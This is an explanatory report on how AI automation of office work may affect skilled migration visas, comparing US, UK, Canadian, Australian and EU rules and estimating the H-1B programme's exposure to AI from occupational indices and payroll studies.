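# AI automation of cognitive work and the future of skilled migration visas

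## How work visas tie the right to stay to skilled work

A work visa gives a foreigner the right to live in a country because of the work that person does or could do there. Most rich countries have a skilled migration regime, a set of special rules for admitting people with degrees, professional training or scarce skills and for deciding whether they may stay permanently. This regime is separate from the routes for relatives, refugees, students and seasonal workers, and it admits people because the government or an employer expects their labour to be useful. Much of that labour is office work, such as programming, engineering design, accounting and analysis, and artificial intelligence (AI) can now do a growing share of it. If employers come to need fewer people for such work, the basis for these migrants' right to stay may weaken.

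Governments select skilled migrants in two basic ways. Under an employer-sponsored visa, a named employer offers a specific job, and officials check how much skill it takes, what it pays and sometimes whether a local worker could fill it. Under a points-tested visa, officials score applicants on traits such as age, education, language and work experience, and admit the highest scorers, often without any job offer. Canada introduced the first points system in 1967. Sponsorship lets firms choose, and they know what they need this year but also gain from a worker who cannot easily leave. When the state chooses through a points test, it selects people for a working life of several decades and has to guess which traits employers will still pay for at the end of it.

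Most countries combine employer sponsorship with points tests. A points test can reward a job offer, or a nomination from a regional government seeking workers for local employers. The British system is called "points-based", but applicants need 70 points and cannot reach that total without a sponsor's job offer, so in practice it is employer sponsorship. Elsewhere, a person can arrive on a sponsored visa, gain local experience, and then score enough points to stay permanently.

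Visa rules can take account of demand for labour at three stages. At admission, the government may require that an employer wants to hire the migrant. During the stay, it may require that the migrant still has a sponsoring employer, so anyone who loses their job has only a limited time, called the grace period, to find another sponsor or leave. The government may also require proof of skilled work before granting settlement, which is permanent residence that no longer depends on a particular job. If demand for programmers fell, the admission rules would affect people abroad, while the rules on continued stay and settlement would affect migrants who have already moved their families.

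### Five systems in late 2026

The H-1B is the main US temporary visa for foreign professionals. It covers "specialty occupations", which the Congressional Research Service, in *The H-1B Visa for Specialty Occupation Workers* (2025), describes as jobs that require highly specialized knowledge and at least a bachelor's degree in the specific field. Congress caps new visas at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with a graduate degree from a US university, but universities and nonprofit or government research organisations are exempt. Other employers want far more workers than the cap allows, so the immigration agency, USCIS, chooses among registered workers by a lottery that now favours better-paid jobs. Before petitioning for a selected worker, the employer must have the Labor Department certify a labor condition application (LCA), in which the employer attests, among other things, that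 it will pay at least the prevailing wage and will not worsen conditions for its other staff. H-1B status lasts up to three years, and the employer can renew it for three more. The worker may take pay only from the employer that petitioned, according to *About H-1B Visas*, Dartmouth's guide for its foreign staff.

To get a UK Skilled Worker visa, a worker needs a licensed sponsor, which assigns them a certificate for one job in one occupation. Since July 2025, the occupation must normally be skilled to degree level (RQF 6 in the national framework). Occupations below that level qualify only if they are on a shortage list, or under transitional rules for people who already held the visa. The July 2025 changes also raised the standard minimum salary to £41,700 a year or the going rate for the occupation, whichever is higher, with lower minimums for some groups. The visa lasts up to five years,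 and the worker can renew it as long as a sponsor employs them on qualifying terms. Under the long-standing rule, workers could apply for settlement after five years if their employer confirmed that it still needed them and paid them enough. In May 2025 the government proposed making the normal wait ten years, with earlier settlement for some, including high earners. Workers on the longer wait would spend twice as many years in which losing their job could end their right to stay.

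Canada's Express Entry manages applications for permanent residence under three federal programmes for skilled workers. Candidates enter a pool, where the Comprehensive Ranking System scores them out of 1,200 for age, education, language, work experience and other factors. A nomination from a province adds 600 points, which in practice secures an invitation to apply. The immigration department invites the top scorers in periodic rounds, and since 2023 it has also held rounds for particular groups, such as health workers, tradespeople and French speakers. A job offer earned 50 or 200 points until March 2025, when the government abolished these points to stop the sale of fake offers. Candidates can therefore be selected without a job offer, but each programme still requires at least a year of past skilled work. Successful applicants become permanent residents straight away, and losing a job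 does not affect their status. Many of them, however, have already spent years in Canada on temporary permits, some of which bind the holder to one employer.

Australia has both employer-sponsored and points-tested skilled visas. Its Skills in Demand visa, which replaced an earlier sponsored visa in December 2024, lasts up to four years. One stream covers occupations on an official list. Another is open to any occupation except trades, machine operators, drivers and labourers, but it requires a high salary, set at a minimum of 135,000 Australian dollars at launch and indexed since. An employer can nominate the holder for permanent residence after two years of sponsored work, which can be spread across several approved sponsors. The points-tested visas require no employer. Applicants must have an occupation on a skilled list, a favourable assessment of their qualifications, and at least 65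 points for age, English, education and experience. The government then invites the strongest. The Skilled Independent visa gives permanent residence from the start, while a related regional visa is provisional and ties its holder to a part of the country rather than a job.

The EU Blue Card is an employer-sponsored visa for highly qualified work, issued by all member states except Denmark and Ireland. Applicants need a contract or binding job offer of at least six months, with pay above a national threshold. After twelve months, holders can change employers more freely.

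| Visa | Admission | Continued stay | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US H-1B | Job with a sponsor | Job with a sponsor | Usually a permanent job offer from a sponsor |
| UK Skilled Worker | Job with a sponsor | Job with a sponsor | Sponsor must still need the worker |
| Canada, Express Entry | No job offer; past skilled work | No job | Comes with admission |
| Australia, Skills in Demand | Job with a sponsor | Job with a sponsor | Usually an employer's nomination |
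| Australia, Skilled Independent | No job offer; listed occupation | No job | Comes with admission |
| EU Blue Card | Job offer or contract | Qualifying job, easier to change after a year | Years of residence and a stable income |

Dependence on a job lasts longest in the United States, because of the queue for permanent residence, the "green card". Most H-1B workers who want to settle need an employer to petition for them a second time. The U.S. Department of State's *Visa Bulletin* for July 2026 puts the supply of employment-based green cards at a minimum of 140,000 a year and states that no country may take more than 7% of the combined family and employment total. Applied to the employment-based share alone, 7% is 9,800 a year, and spouses and children also use up places. *Who wins the H-1B lottery?*, a Hoover Institution paper, found that people born in India accounted for 67% of the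 petitions that employers filed after the lotteries for fiscal years 2021 to 2024. At that rate, about 57,000 Indians a year would enter under the H-1B cap. Not all of them want to stay, and India can receive green cards that other countries leave unused, but the gap is wide enough to explain a very long queue.

*US Visa Bulletin December 2026* (Business Today, 2026) gives the cut-off dates for Indian applicants as 1 November 2013 for the advanced-degree category and 22 January 2014 for skilled workers and professionals. People now at the front of the line joined it about thirteen years ago. In July, the State Department showed no queue in the advanced-degree category for applicants from most other countries, while India had used up its allotment for the year. Engineers from different countries who work for the same employer can therefore depend on it for very different lengths of time.

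Workers whose green card applications are pending can extend H-1B status beyond six years, but each extension again requires an employer. This dependence has drawbacks even when nobody loses a job. Britta Glennon, an economist at the Wharton School, told PBS News that it could hold down wages and promotions in the long run because H-1B workers find it much harder to change jobs (Grabenstein, 2026, *Trump says skilled foreign workers take jobs away from Americans*). According to the Congressional Research Service, USCIS approved more than 386,000 H-1B petitions in fiscal 2023, 69% of them for continuing employment. A drop in employers' demand would thus affect many workers already in the country as well as the 85,000 newcomers.

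### How many people, and in what work

*International Migration Outlook 2026* (2026), published in November by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, gives the widest count. OECD members received 6.1 million new permanent immigrants in 2025, 1.6% fewer than in 2024 and the second annual fall in a row, according to Arab News's *Migration to 'developed' countries declines for second year* (2026). Permanent labour migration, however, rose by 13%. It had fallen by 21% in 2024, according to the previous edition of the OECD report. If that 2024 figure has not been revised, permanent labour migration in 2025 was still about a tenth below its 2023 level.

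The rise in 2025 is weak evidence about demand for skilled work. EconoTimes, in *OECD Reports Second Straight Decline in Permanent Migration* (2026), noted that the OECD's definition includes people who change status inside a country and people who move within free-movement areas such as the EU. The category also covers work of every skill level, and the new *Outlook* has a special chapter on labour migration in long-term care, which is hands-on work. Totals across all categories rose in some countries and fell in others, often for administrative reasons. Portugal's more than doubled to about 313,700 as officials worked through a backlog of applications, and Italy's grew by 46%, partly because the government had widened its labour routes. Totals fell in the United States (more than 1.2 million, down 14%), Canada (393,800, down 19%) and the UK (295,800, down 32%). These counts include relatives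 and refugees, and policy changed in the same years, so they cannot show what employers wanted.

Permanent migration totals do not include temporary workers. The OECD reported about 2.3 million temporary work permits and authorisations in 2024, excluding Poland, 26% more than in 2019. An H-1B worker is counted as temporary until they get a green card, which for an Indian engineer may come more than a decade after arrival.

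Nearly 70% of the H-1B workers in the USCIS report for fiscal 2025 came from India and another 12% from China, Grabenstein reported. Most worked in technology, and their median pay was $133,000 a year, and $103,000 for those starting out. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle were among the ten largest H-1B employers.

In the same year, software developers made up 31.4% of the 910,968 positions that the U.S. Department of Labor certified, according to its *LCA (H-1B, H-1B1, and E-3) Temporary Specialty Occupations Program* statistics. Seven of the ten most common occupations were in computing, including developers, testers, data scientists and IT managers, and these seven accounted for half of all positions. Physical and occupational therapists, who treat patients in person, made up 6.5%.

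LCA figures count the positions employers intend to fill, which far exceed the number they do fill. The department certified 60,036 positions for Amazon's main services company, whereas Grabenstein gave about 9,300 H-1B workers for Amazon as a whole. One firm can also distort an occupation's share. Grandison Management accounted for 57,840 positions, nearly as many as both groups of therapists combined. The figures also cover two smaller visas, the H-1B1 for Chileans and Singaporeans and the E-3 for Australians. Data on approved petitions are more reliable but older, and they are even more concentrated in computing. Computer-related occupations made up 65% of approved petitions in fiscal 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service, followed by architecture, engineering and surveying at 10%.

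H-1B newcomers are also young and highly educated. Of the 363,024 approved petitions from the four lotteries that the Hoover Institution examined, 46% were for people in their late twenties or early thirties with a graduate degree, a group that makes up 3% of the US working-age population. Seventy percent had studied computing or engineering. Among those with a master's degree or more, 71% were already in the country on a student visa. Many of them paid tuition at an American university as a first step towards an H-1B, so a change in their job prospects would matter to universities too.

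### What automation of cognitive work means

Cognitive work produces information or decisions, such as a program, a contract, a set of accounts, a diagnosis or a design. Automating it means that a machine does tasks that used to require a trained person's reasoning. Because an occupation combines many tasks, a machine can take over a large part of a job without eliminating it. In late 2026, the strongest AI systems work as agents. Given a goal, they plan the steps, look things up, write and run code, check the result and try again, alone or in groups. In software, they can often turn instructions into tested code for projects that would take an experienced engineer a day or several days. They also draft and review documents, analyse data and answer technical questions across most professions. They still make mistakes that somebody has to catch, and they cannot treat a patient's knee or take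 legal responsibility for a bridge. Firms also do not use these systems for everything they can do. Researchers measure AI's potential reach as "AI exposure", the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, which is not a forecast of job loss.

### From AI to fewer visas: the argument in outline

The argument that AI will shrink skilled migration combines several claims, each of which could be false even if the others are true. The first two are that visas follow demand for skilled work and that AI lowers that demand. Countries would therefore admit fewer skilled migrants, and some of those already admitted would lose the jobs their status depends on. The countries they come from would then be affected too.

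How closely the number of skilled work visas follows employers' demand depends on the visa system's design. In a sponsored system without a cap, such as Britain's, each visa requires a job offer, so the number of visas falls when employers offer fewer of these jobs. The US cap weakens this link. By the Hoover Institution's count, employers submitted 1.8 million registrations for the fiscal 2021 to 2024 lotteries, and about one in five led to an approved petition. The registrations overstate demand because several employers could register the same person, but demand still clearly exceeded supply. Under such a cap, a moderate fall in demand reduces the number of unsuccessful applicants without reducing admissions. New visas would fall only if demand dropped below the cap of 85,000.

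In a points system, the link between visas and skilled work depends on political decisions. Canada can keep inviting engineers after its employers have stopped looking for them, until the government changes its targets or its formula. The damage would first appear in the work newcomers find rather than in their number. This makes visa counts from different countries hard to compare as evidence of AI's effects.

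It is still unclear whether AI reduces demand for skilled workers. It could cause displacement, where demand for human labour falls because machines do the tasks. It could also lead to complementarity, where AI makes skilled workers more valuable and employers may then want more of them. Both can happen in one occupation, for instance if firms hire fewer beginners and compete harder for experienced staff. This would matter a great deal for a visa that draws so heavily on recent graduates.

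A fall in visas would not prove that AI had caused it, because governments have tightened their rules in the same years that AI improved. Grabenstein reported, for example, that the Trump administration has proposed a filing fee of $103,265 for H-1B applicants. Fewer visas also don't always mean less demand for skilled migrants. Glennon's research shows that companies that cannot get H-1B visas hire more abroad. They sometimes place the same worker in an office in Canada or England, so the job still exists and the worker may still migrate.

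As the table above shows, the risk to people already admitted depends on whether their right to stay is tied to a job. A software engineer who has settled in Canada or Australia and loses a job to automation keeps the right to stay. The same engineer on an H-1B or a Skilled Worker visa has to find a new sponsor before the grace period ends, in a labour market where the same technology may have reduced demand for their skills.

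AI could help or hurt the countries that skilled migrants leave. Emigration can cause brain drain, a fall in a country's stock of educated people. It can also cause brain gain, if the chance of a job abroad leads more additional people to get educated than the number who leave. The migration premium, the extra earnings from doing skilled work abroad instead of at home, attracts them. If AI cuts that premium, fewer graduates leave, but fewer young people may choose the degrees that used to lead abroad. India is the most exposed to either effect through the H-1B, because it supplies more than two thirds of the workers and most of them work in computing.

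## How exposed visa occupations are to AI

AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. It can show which visa occupations AI is most likely to change and how many visas go to them, but it is not enough to predict what will happen to work visas.

Researchers measure exposure in three main ways. They compare AI's capabilities with the abilities a job needs, rate a job's tasks one by one, or count the tasks people already use AI for. All three methods start from O*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes the tasks and abilities of roughly a thousand occupations.

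### Comparing AI with human abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans published a widely cited index of this kind in 2021, and Statistics Canada's *Experimental Estimates of Potential Artificial Intelligence Occupational Exposure in Canada* (2024) explains the arithmetic. They took 52 abilities from O*NET, such as written comprehension and manual dexterity, and ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and language modelling. They scored how closely each application relates to each ability, and the ten scores for an ability add up to its exposure, A. O*NET also gives two numbers for each ability in each occupation, its prevalence (L) and its importance (I). An occupation's exposure is the average of A over all 52 abilities, with L × I as the weight:

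exposure = Σ (A × L × I) ÷ Σ (L × I)

Suppose a job used only two abilities, one with an exposure of 8 and a weight of 3, and the other with an exposure of 2 and a weight of 1. The job's exposure would be (8 × 3 + 2 × 1) ÷ 4 = 6.5. This number is useful only for ranking jobs, such as an accountant above a roofer, and not for estimating how much of the accountant's day AI could take over.

### Rating tasks

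*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used a more concrete test, classifying the 19,265 tasks in O*NET by whether a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind ChatGPT, could cut the time a person needs for the task by at least half without lowering the quality. Tasks counted as directly exposed if an LLM alone could save that much time. Tasks that would need extra software built around the LLM went into a separate category, and all others counted as not exposed. Human raters and GPT-4 both applied these rules.

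The ratings give each occupation three scores. The lowest, α, counts only directly exposed tasks. The middle score, β, adds half of the tasks that need extra software, and the highest, ζ, adds all of them. In an occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which two were directly exposed and four needed extra software, α would be 20%, β 40% and ζ 60%. By the human ratings, the average US occupation scored 14%, 30% and 46%. The range is wide because much of the exposure depended on software that nobody had built by 2023.

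Exposure rose with the preparation a job requires, but fell at the highest of O*NET's five preparation levels. No workers at the lowest level were in occupations with a β above 50%, compared with 34.5% at the fourth level and 26.5% at the fifth. Exposure was higher in occupations that rely on programming and writing, and lower in those that rely on science and critical thinking. A visa for graduates can therefore cover both very exposed programmers and less exposed scientists.

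These ratings have known weaknesses. The human raters knew LLMs well but were unfamiliar with most of the occupations, and under β they and GPT-4 agreed on only about two thirds of the ratings. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis would largely fail if task lists do not represent how people do their jobs.

The ratings are also out of date, because AI has improved a lot since 2023. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, rated the O*NET tasks again for four stages of the technology. They split the tasks into 99,157 subtasks and used language models from three companies to rate each one on how much time AI could save, whether AI could finish it to a professional standard without a person, and whether a person keeps an advantage, for example because the work needs physical presence or legal authority. Averaging these ratings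 gives a score out of 100. The mean score across occupations rose from about 12 before generative AI to 27 with early chatbots, 36 with models that reason through a problem before answering, and 45 with AI agents.

Using AI models to judge AI is a weakness. The three models gave scores at different levels but ranked occupations in a very similar order, with correlations above 0.9. The scores are therefore better for comparing a programmer's exposure with a therapist's than for estimating what share of either job AI could do.

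### Counting what people use AI for

Observed exposure also takes into account how much people use AI for a job's tasks. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combines the 2023 task ratings with data from the AI company Anthropic on how people use its Claude models. A task counts as covered if an LLM could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Tasks that Claude does by itself get full weight, and tasks it helps a person with get half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each. If workers spent half their time on tasks that Claude automates, a fifth on tasks it helps with and the rest on tasks that aren't covered, observed exposure would be 50% + (½ × 20%) = 60%.

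Observed exposure was far below the theoretical scores. In computer and mathematical occupations, LLMs could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but observed exposure was 33%. Laws and the need for special software or human checks can slow adoption. For instance, raters in 2023 judged that an LLM could speed up authorising drug refills, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude used for it.

Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure at 75%, according to the list CBS News published. Financial and investment analysts scored 57%, software quality assurance analysts 52% and information security analysts 49%. Occupations that scored zero, such as cooks and motorcycle mechanics, employed 30% of US workers.

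Usage data also reflect who a company's customers are. Programmers use Claude heavily, which raises the scores of computing jobs. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. People used it mostly to learn, communicate and write, but computing occupations still scored high, as did sales and office support. These scores also took account of how well the chatbot did each activity. Because two products with different users gave a similar result for computing, Claude's popularity with programmers is unlikely to fully explain the high scores of computing jobs.

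### Allowing for complementarity

Pizzinelli and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund adjusted the Felten index in 2023 for complementarity, the degree to which AI makes workers more valuable instead of replacing them. Statistics Canada uses their method, which estimates complementarity, θ, from six features of a job:

- communication, such as speaking face to face or in public
- responsibility for outcomes and for other people's health
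- physical conditions, such as working outdoors or close to others
- the consequences of errors, and the freedom and frequency of decisions
- how unstructured the work is and how little of it machines already do
- the education and training it requires

Each feature gets a score of up to 100, and θ is the average of the six divided by 100. The adjusted exposure is then:

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − w × (θ − lowest θ of any occupation))

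The researcher chooses the weight w, from 0 (no adjustment) to 1. If w is 1 and the lowest θ in the economy is 0.4, a job with an exposure of 6.5 and a θ of 0.7 would have an adjusted exposure of 6.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 4.55.

Statistics Canada grouped workers by unadjusted exposure and complementarity separately, rather than by this combined score. It rated an occupation high on either measure if it scored above the median for all occupations. In May 2021, about 4.2 million employees (31%) were in jobs with high exposure and low complementarity, 3.9 million (29%) in jobs with high exposure and high complementarity, and 5.4 million (40%) in jobs with low exposure.

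The 60% figure is the share of Canadian workers in occupations with above-median exposure. A median split puts half of all occupations in the high-exposure group whatever AI can do, so the figure doesn't show that AI could do much of the work in 60% of jobs. Complementarity also depends partly on judgment, because Pizzinelli and colleagues assumed that people will stay in charge where mistakes are grave or contact is personal. The calculation uses no data on pay or hiring. The groups can still show how workers on a given visa differ from the workforce as a whole.

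### The exposure of the H-1B

The exposure of a visa programme is the average exposure of its occupations, weighted by their shares of the visas:

programme exposure = Σ (occupation's share of visas × occupation's exposure score)

If 60% of visas went to an occupation that scored 80 and 40% to one that scored 30, the programme would score 48 + 12 = 60.

LCA statistics break down H-1B jobs by detailed occupation, but they count intended jobs rather than visas. In the U.S. Department of Labor's figures for fiscal 2025, the ten largest occupations account for 547,246 of the 910,968 certified positions, or 60%. The table matches these ten with Statistics Canada's occupational categories. The matching and all the results that follow are this report's own calculations.

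| US occupations | Share of the ten occupations' positions | Canadian category | High exposure, low complementarity | High exposure, high complementarity | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers and five other computing occupations | 79.0% | Computer and information systems professionals | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Physical and occupational therapists | 10.9% | Health professionals except nurses | 0% | 86% | 14% |
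| Electronics engineers | 5.9% | Engineers | 13% | 87% | 0% |
| Computer and information systems managers | 4.2% | Managers | 6% | 87% | 7% |

Multiplying each share of positions by the percentage with high exposure and low complementarity, then adding the results, gives 79.0 + 0 + 0.8 + 0.3, or about 80%. The same calculation gives 18% with high exposure and high complementarity and 2% with low exposure. Among all Canadian employees, the figures were 31%, 29% and 40%.

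The other 40% of certified positions are in occupations outside the top ten. If none of them had high exposure and low complementarity, the share for all positions would be 0.60 × 80%, or 48%, which is still well above 31%. If all of them did, it would be 88%. Matching occupations differently would matter less. For example, counting IT project managers as managers instead of computer professionals would lower the 80% to 74%.

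In fiscal 2023, 65% of approved petitions were for jobs in computing and 10% were for jobs in architecture, engineering and surveying, which supports the same conclusion. If Canada's computing and engineering categories fit these jobs, at least 66% of approved petitions were for work with high exposure to AI and low complementarity with it.

The H-1B programme's exposure to AI depends heavily on a few large employers. According to the National Foundation for American Policy's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026), more than 60% of Amazon's certified labor condition applications for new employment in fiscal 2025 were for software developers. If Amazon alone changed how it hires programmers, the programme's overall exposure could shift.

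Statistics Canada's *Exposure to artificial intelligence in Canadian jobs* (2024) describes the Canadian results as consistent with evidence from the United States. The scores from Dominski and colleagues allow a direct comparison with US occupations. Between the stage before generative AI and the stage of AI agents, exposure rose by 57.1 points for software developers. It rose by 53.6 points for "computer occupations, all other", the US category that includes IT project managers and computer systems engineers. The average rise across US occupations was about 33 points. The calculation for the H-1B then runs as follows:

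1. Software developers hold 31.4% of certified positions, which contributes 0.314 × 57.1 = 17.9 points.
2. IT project managers and systems engineers hold 7.6%, which contributes 0.076 × 53.6 = 4.1 points.
3. If exposure in the remaining 61% rose only by the average, they contribute 0.61 × 33 = 20.1 points.

The total is about 42 points, compared with 33 for the average US occupation. The assumption in the third step is probably too low for data scientists and software testers and too high for therapists. The US average counts every occupation equally, however many people work in it, so it is only a rough guide to the workforce. Still, the H-1B total would fall below the US average only if exposure in the remaining occupations had risen by less than about 18 points on average, which is unlikely for jobs that require a degree.

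Estimates of the H-1B programme's exposure to AI depend on the measure used. If computing jobs make up 65% of the programme, they contribute 61 percentage points (0.65 × 94) to its theoretical exposure but only 21 points (0.65 × 33) to its observed exposure. AI could therefore change much more H-1B work than Anthropic's usage data showed in early 2026.

### How the rules select exposed occupations

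Jobs that require a degree are likely to be highly exposed to AI. Statistics Canada estimates that 83% of employees with a bachelor's degree and 90% of those with a graduate degree had highly exposed jobs, compared with 27% of those with a trades certificate. Most of these highly exposed graduate jobs also had high complementarity. Only 37% of employees with a bachelor's degree and 32% of those with a graduate degree had jobs with high exposure and low complementarity, compared with 80% for the ten H-1B occupations. Almost all H-1B jobs are highly exposed because they require a degree, and few have high complementarity because they are concentrated in computing.

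The degree-level threshold of the UK Skilled Worker visa also favours occupations that are more exposed to AI. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) ranks 78 groups of British occupations, and the three least exposed are elementary jobs in storage, factories and construction, all far below the visa's skill threshold. Raising that threshold in 2025 probably increased the average exposure of newly sponsored workers, although some office jobs below degree level are also highly exposed. Complementarity depends on which degree-level occupations employers sponsor. The programme would have both high exposure and high complementarity if they mostly sponsored nurses and teachers, but would be more like the H-1B if they mostly sponsored programmers and accountants.

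Minimum salaries do not steer visas away from jobs exposed to AI. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the most exposed quarter of US workers earned 47% more on average than workers with no observed exposure. Tomlinson and colleagues also found a positive correlation between pay and their own exposure score, but it was weak, at 0.13.

### Immigrants and native-born workers

The OECD has found that native-born workers are among the groups more exposed to AI. This is consistent with the results for the H-1B because the OECD's comparison covers immigrants as a whole, who include relatives, refugees and people who came for manual work, as well as professionals. Dominski and colleagues found that exposure rose by only 9.5 points for roofers and 11.4 points for maids and housekeeping cleaners, so a group with many people in such jobs will have a low average.

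A hypothetical example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose one in ten immigrant workers is a software developer, and exposure rose by 57 points for the developer and 25 points for each of the other nine. The average rise for all ten is about 28 points, below the 33 for US occupations, even though the developer's rise is far above 33.

Skilled visas select workers who are more exposed to AI than immigrants as a whole. A study of all immigrants could suggest that AI is mainly a problem for native-born workers, even though most people on the largest US skilled visa do highly exposed work. Massenkoff and McCrory found that, among US workers in late 2022, people with graduate degrees made up 17.4% of the most exposed group but only 4.5% of the group with no exposure. The most exposed group was also almost twice as likely to be Asian. This fits a visa whose holders come mostly from India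 and China, although the comparison is by ethnicity rather than birthplace.

### Four test cases

Software developers score high on every measure. Statistics Canada puts all computer and information systems professionals in the group with high exposure and low complementarity. Dominski and colleagues list developers among the ten occupations whose exposure rose most, and 79% of developers in a US survey said they used generative AI at work. However, exposure does not predict how many developers employers will want. The number of computer and information systems professionals in Canada grew by 39% between 2016 and 2021, the fastest growth of 28 occupational categories. Statistics Canada noted that these workers also build and maintain AI systems. This growth came before ChatGPT, so it shows only that demand was strong before then.

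Statistics Canada classes all nursing professionals as having high exposure to AI and high complementarity with it, which puts them in the more exposed half of occupations, along with programmers. An index based on abilities can give this result because nurses need to read, reason and communicate, and AI can do some of each. But O*NET's tasks for acute care nurses include setting up and monitoring ventilators and catheters, and a language model cannot insert a catheter. For nurses, "high exposure" is best read to mean that AI may change the paperwork and some decisions, but a person still has to be at the bedside.

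Accountants are among Canada's business and finance professionals, all of whom have high exposure to AI and low complementarity with it. That label is too simple, because AI can take over more of some accounting tasks than others. Dominski and colleagues divide the preparation of a tax return into gathering documents, computing taxable income, entering data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorising submission. AI can do much of the computing and data entry, but a client may still want to talk to a person, and someone has to take responsibility for the return. A junior who mainly enters data is therefore more at risk than a partner who advises clients. Whether firms need fewer accountants depends on how they divide the remaining work.

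Electricians have low exposure on Statistics Canada's index, as do all workers in its category for industrial, electrical and construction trades. The index leaves out advances in robotics, so the low rating reflects what software can do and may not last. For now, electricians seem safer from AI than the other three occupations, but degree requirements like those of the H-1B and the UK Skilled Worker visa often make them the hardest of the four to sponsor.

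### What exposure leaves out

Workers in exposed occupations do not necessarily use AI. In *From Exposure to Adoption*, Henseke (2026) analysed a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries and found that 12% used generative AI for their job, with national figures ranging from under 3% to about 25%. Workers in exposed occupations were more likely to use it, and this link was stronger among graduates, people whose jobs involve abstract tasks, and people in workplaces where employees had a say in decisions. Skilled migrants are usually graduates whose jobs involve abstract tasks, so their use of AI may follow exposure more closely than other workers' does. Even so, use can differ widely between similar jobs. According to Dominski and colleagues, exposure rose by almost the same amount for web developers (56.1 points) as for software developers (57.1), but only 43% of web developers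 used generative AI, against 79% of software developers.

Exposure also doesn't measure how demand changes when AI makes work cheaper. If AI halves the labour needed to write a program, the price may fall and customers may order more programs. If orders double, firms need as many programmers as before. If orders rise by half, they need a quarter fewer (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). Exposure is the same in both cases, but employers would want to sponsor different numbers of workers.

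New tasks are missing as well, because O*NET lists the work people already do. AI can create work, such as checking its output or connecting it to a company's systems, and some of that work may go to the occupations whose old tasks it takes over. Henseke found no detectable effect of AI adoption on the loss or creation of tasks in Europe, but the survey dates from 2024, before AI agents came into wide use.

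Past measures of this kind call for caution. Massenkoff and McCrory cite a well-known estimate that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, most of those jobs had kept growing. The estimate may have correctly identified the jobs firms could move abroad, but firms did not necessarily choose to move them.

Finally, an occupation's average exposure hides differences between its workers. Two jobs with the same exposure can have different prospects if AI does a little of every task in one and all of a few tasks in the other, because the worker in the second job can concentrate on the remaining tasks. Younger workers also tend to do a narrower set of tasks, as Dominski and colleagues point out, while experienced workers cover a wider range, some of which still needs human judgment. An LCA can give the same occupation code to a recent graduate who fixes small bugs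 and a senior engineer who designs the whole system. H-1B newcomers are mostly young, so an average for all software developers may understate how much of the newcomers' work AI can do.

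## Whether AI has reduced demand for the work that skilled migrants do

An occupation's exposure to AI does not determine how many workers employers want in it. When demand weakens, employers may hire fewer people, lay off existing staff, pay less, or keep the jobs but change the tasks. Each affects migrants differently, though public debate often treats them all as job losses.

A drop in hiring mainly affects people who don't yet have a work visa, including foreign students who need a sponsor when they graduate. Layoffs affect people who have already moved, and start their grace period. Falling pay can put a job below a visa's minimum salary even if the employer still wants the worker. When tasks change, the number of jobs may stay the same while employers look for different skills.

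Employment can also fall without layoffs if firms hire fewer people than leave. Suppose a firm has 100 junior programmers, and 20 leave each year for promotions or other jobs. If it hires only 10 replacements, it will have 90 a year later.

### Young workers in US payroll data

The best-known evidence that AI has reduced hiring comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026, at firms that stayed in the data throughout. They used the 2023 task ratings to divide occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed to AI.

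Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore see no sign of economy-wide job losses from AI, and cite other researchers who reached the same conclusion in 2025, including Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank.

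The widely quoted figure of 16% comes from an earlier version of the study, which used data to September 2025 and a regression that adjusted for changes at each firm, so it is not comparable with the 19%. Under the newer, simpler method, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026.

The gap comes mainly from hiring. After 2022, young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, by at least as much as those in the least exposed occupations. Layoffs would have made them more likely to leave. Base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed jobs, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a software engineer's pay.

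The strongest sign that AI contributed to job losses among young workers is how people use it in the affected occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on Claude conversations to separate occupations where people hand over whole tasks from those where they mostly work with the AI. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of automated use. The effect shrank steadily with age. Collaborative use was associated with no such fall, and with small employment gains for workers over 40. Higher interest rates alone would not obviously produce this pattern.

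Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless call their results descriptive and give several reasons for caution. One is that exposed occupations were already following a different path before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. About 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom, and the remaining 17 may be due to AI or something else.

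Adjusting for education changes the estimate even more. Without any adjustment, young people's employment fell by 18 points in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed. After adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap is 9 points and only weakly significant. The smaller number is the better estimate of AI's effect if graduates' jobs suffered for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is good at exactly what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect, and the larger number is better.

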